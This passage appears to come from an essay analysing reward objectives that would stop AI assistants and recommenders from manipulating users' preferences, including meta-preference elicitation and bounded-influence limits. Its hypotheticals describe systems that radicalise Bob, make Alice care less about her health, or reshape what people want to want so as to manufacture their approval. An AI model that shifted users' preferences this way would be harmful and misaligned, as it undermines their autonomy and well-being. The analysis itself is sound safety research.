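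Natural-shift reward and path-specific objectives resemble Dietz's choice-relative view, on which whoever is choosing ignores satisfied desires that exist only because of that choice. If somebody else were going to hypnotise Joan, both would count her coming desire, so an assistant would order the book. Neither would reward the assistant for creating the desire. Dietz objected that this view makes Joan's well-being depend on who is judging, but that matters much less for machines, because two systems can have different objectives without contradicting each other, just as two people can have different reasons to act.

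The objectives differ if the assistant has already given Joan the desire by accident. Natural-shift reward still depends on what she would have wanted without the assistant, so it gives the assistant no reward for getting her the book. That fails Dietz's test that satisfying a desire should benefit someone once she has it. A path-specific objective passes if it starts each new decision from her present preferences. But every accidental change then becomes part of the new starting point, so many small changes could take her preferences far from the original ones.

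An assistant that ignores desires that depend on the choice also ignores the harm of frustrating them. If it held the tastes of Heathwood's patient Steven fixed, it would have no reason to recommend the drug that would make him like the cold in Fargo over the one that would make him prefer warm weather. Derek's case goes wrong for the same reason, because the assistant ignores the dislike of poetry that it is about to produce.

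Privileged reward resembles theories that count only the desires of an ideal self. Dietz asked whether that self should be Joan before or after the hypnosis, and we can ask the same about Bob before or after the videos. The problem is more serious for a designer, who has to put something in the reward function, than for a philosopher, who can say that Joan's good is whatever she would want if fully informed, without knowing what that is.

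### Letting users say how they want to change

Most of these objectives treat a change that a user hoped for the same as one she would have dreaded. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, criticise the penalty for preference shifts and path-specific objectives for this reason. They argue that a system has to learn people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. For example, someone may enjoy a film and wish he didn't. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, so as not to miss out on a whole cuisine. That author would benefit from an app that gradually made mushrooms appealing.

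People also care about how they change. Someone may be happy to come to love opera by listening to it, but not by having a system change her tastes without permission. Ashton and Franklin suggest that before showing a recommendation, a system should predict how it would change the user and ask whether she is comfortable with that. They compare this to film ratings, which warn viewers about a film's contents. A system could also tell a user what it believes she likes. If it tells her that she seems to love musicals from the 1970s and she disagrees, it can treat her recent viewing as an anomaly.

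This supplies the information missing from the numbers for Bob and Diana. A tired Diana may well wish she were someone who exercised, while Bob would be horrified to become a conspiracy theorist. It helps less with Derek, who would probably agree to let the assistant make him a poet even after hearing that he would hate it. If making him a poet would be a mistake, it would be for some reason other than a lack of consent.

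A system also has to find out what people want to want, and clicks are poor evidence of that. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, models a user whose reflective side decides whether to open something and whose impulsive side decides how long to stay. To teach the system that she wants less tempting material, she has to turn down some things she would have enjoyed. This is worthwhile only if she looks far enough ahead, and users who don't end up with what holds their attention longest. A button that takes a little effort to press and brings no direct benefit makes it much easier for users to signal what they want. Shirali assumes that users' interests stay fixed, so the button helps them express preferences they already have but may do nothing to stop a system from changing those preferences.

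If designers learn a user's meta-preferences, they still have to decide how to use them. Carroll and colleagues suggest scoring a change from one set of preferences to another according to each set. Adding these scores to the total would only delay the change in Bob. To prevent it, his objection would have to be a limit that no later gain could override.

Carroll and colleagues cite Nora Ammann's work on how to tell acceptable ways of changing people's values from unacceptable ones, which she calls the problem of legitimate value change. Asking people for permission is one answer, but people are often glad of changes they could not have consented to, as in the earlier case of Sam, whose school taught him to love novels.

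### Limits on the size and speed of change

Kanwal and Tran use "meta-preferences" more broadly, for limits on how a system may change people. Within those limits, the system tries to improve people's lives as best it can. One of the limits, which they call bounded influence, restricts how far preferences may move from a baseline. Let Δ(t) be the distance at step t between the preferences a person would have on average with the system's policy and those she would have on average with the baseline policy. The designer chooses two numbers, B and δ, and allows only policies for which

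Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step.

For example, suppose a woman's interest in true crime, on a scale from 0 to 10, would stay at 2 without the app. If the app raises it to 3, then 4, then 5, and it stays at 5 for another step, its distances from 2 are 1, 2, 3 and 3, which add up to 9. This is allowed with B = 10 and δ = 3. But if her interest stays at 5 for one more step, the sum reaches 12, which exceeds B. A fixed limit on the sum therefore counts against even small changes if they last, and would eventually rule out a music teacher whose pupil went on loving music. Designers could avoid this by using the teacher as the baseline or by limiting only the largest distance.

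Kanwal and Tran intend the limit on each step to control the speed of change, but it allows the woman's interest to jump from 2 to 5 in a single step, since the distance is then 3. To limit speed, a designer would have to restrict how much the distance can grow from one step to the next. Comparing averages can also hide large changes. If the app had an even chance of moving her interest to 0 or to 4, the average would still be 2, and the measured influence would be zero. Both faults look easy to repair, and Kanwal and Tran present their formulas as a sketch.

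Another of their limits forbids a system to increase factual errors in the beliefs that a person's preferences depend on. This would protect Bob if the conspiracy theories are false, but the system could still nudge Diana. Like Dewey's test, it doesn't affect a company that creates a desire honestly, as the yo-yo posters may have done with Nora. They also want a system to keep a person's options open when it is uncertain about what she really wants. Such an assistant might let Derek try poetry for a month but not give up his job.

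### When a system produces the endorsement

Kanwal and Tran's scheme also requires that people not be too dissatisfied when they look back on what happened. Kanwal and Tran judge this by the preferences a person has at the end, so the requirement has the same problem as final reward, because the new Bob is pleased that he saw the videos. Asking people for their meta-preferences has a similar weakness. Ashton and Franklin admit that a system could first change what people want to want and then change their other preferences with their full approval, though they don't know how easy that would be.

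One reply is that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. A fast-food restaurant may change what a man wants for lunch, as Ashton and Franklin say, but it won't change his wish to be healthy. This is plausible for a single lunch but less reassuring about an assistant that talks to him every day for years. Alice's assistant, for example, succeeded by making her care less about her health.

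Designers could instead go by the meta-preferences people had before they started using the system. The system could not then earn people's approval by changing what they approve of. But this applies initial reward to what people want to want, and it has the same drawback. If a woman was brought up to think she shouldn't want a career, her assistant would help her to go on not wanting one, even after she had begun to question her upbringing.

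Limits on influence are a better reply, as long as they cover meta-preferences as well as ordinary ones. If a system can only slightly change what people want to want, it can't manufacture much approval. Designers could also treat meta-preferences as delicate, in Farquhar and colleagues' sense, and score each action as if it had no effect on them. The system would then gain nothing by changing what people approve of, although it might still do so by accident. Both methods need a baseline, which is especially hard to find for meta-preferences. If a girl has talked to an assistant since she was six, a designer would have to say what sort of person she would have wanted to become without one.
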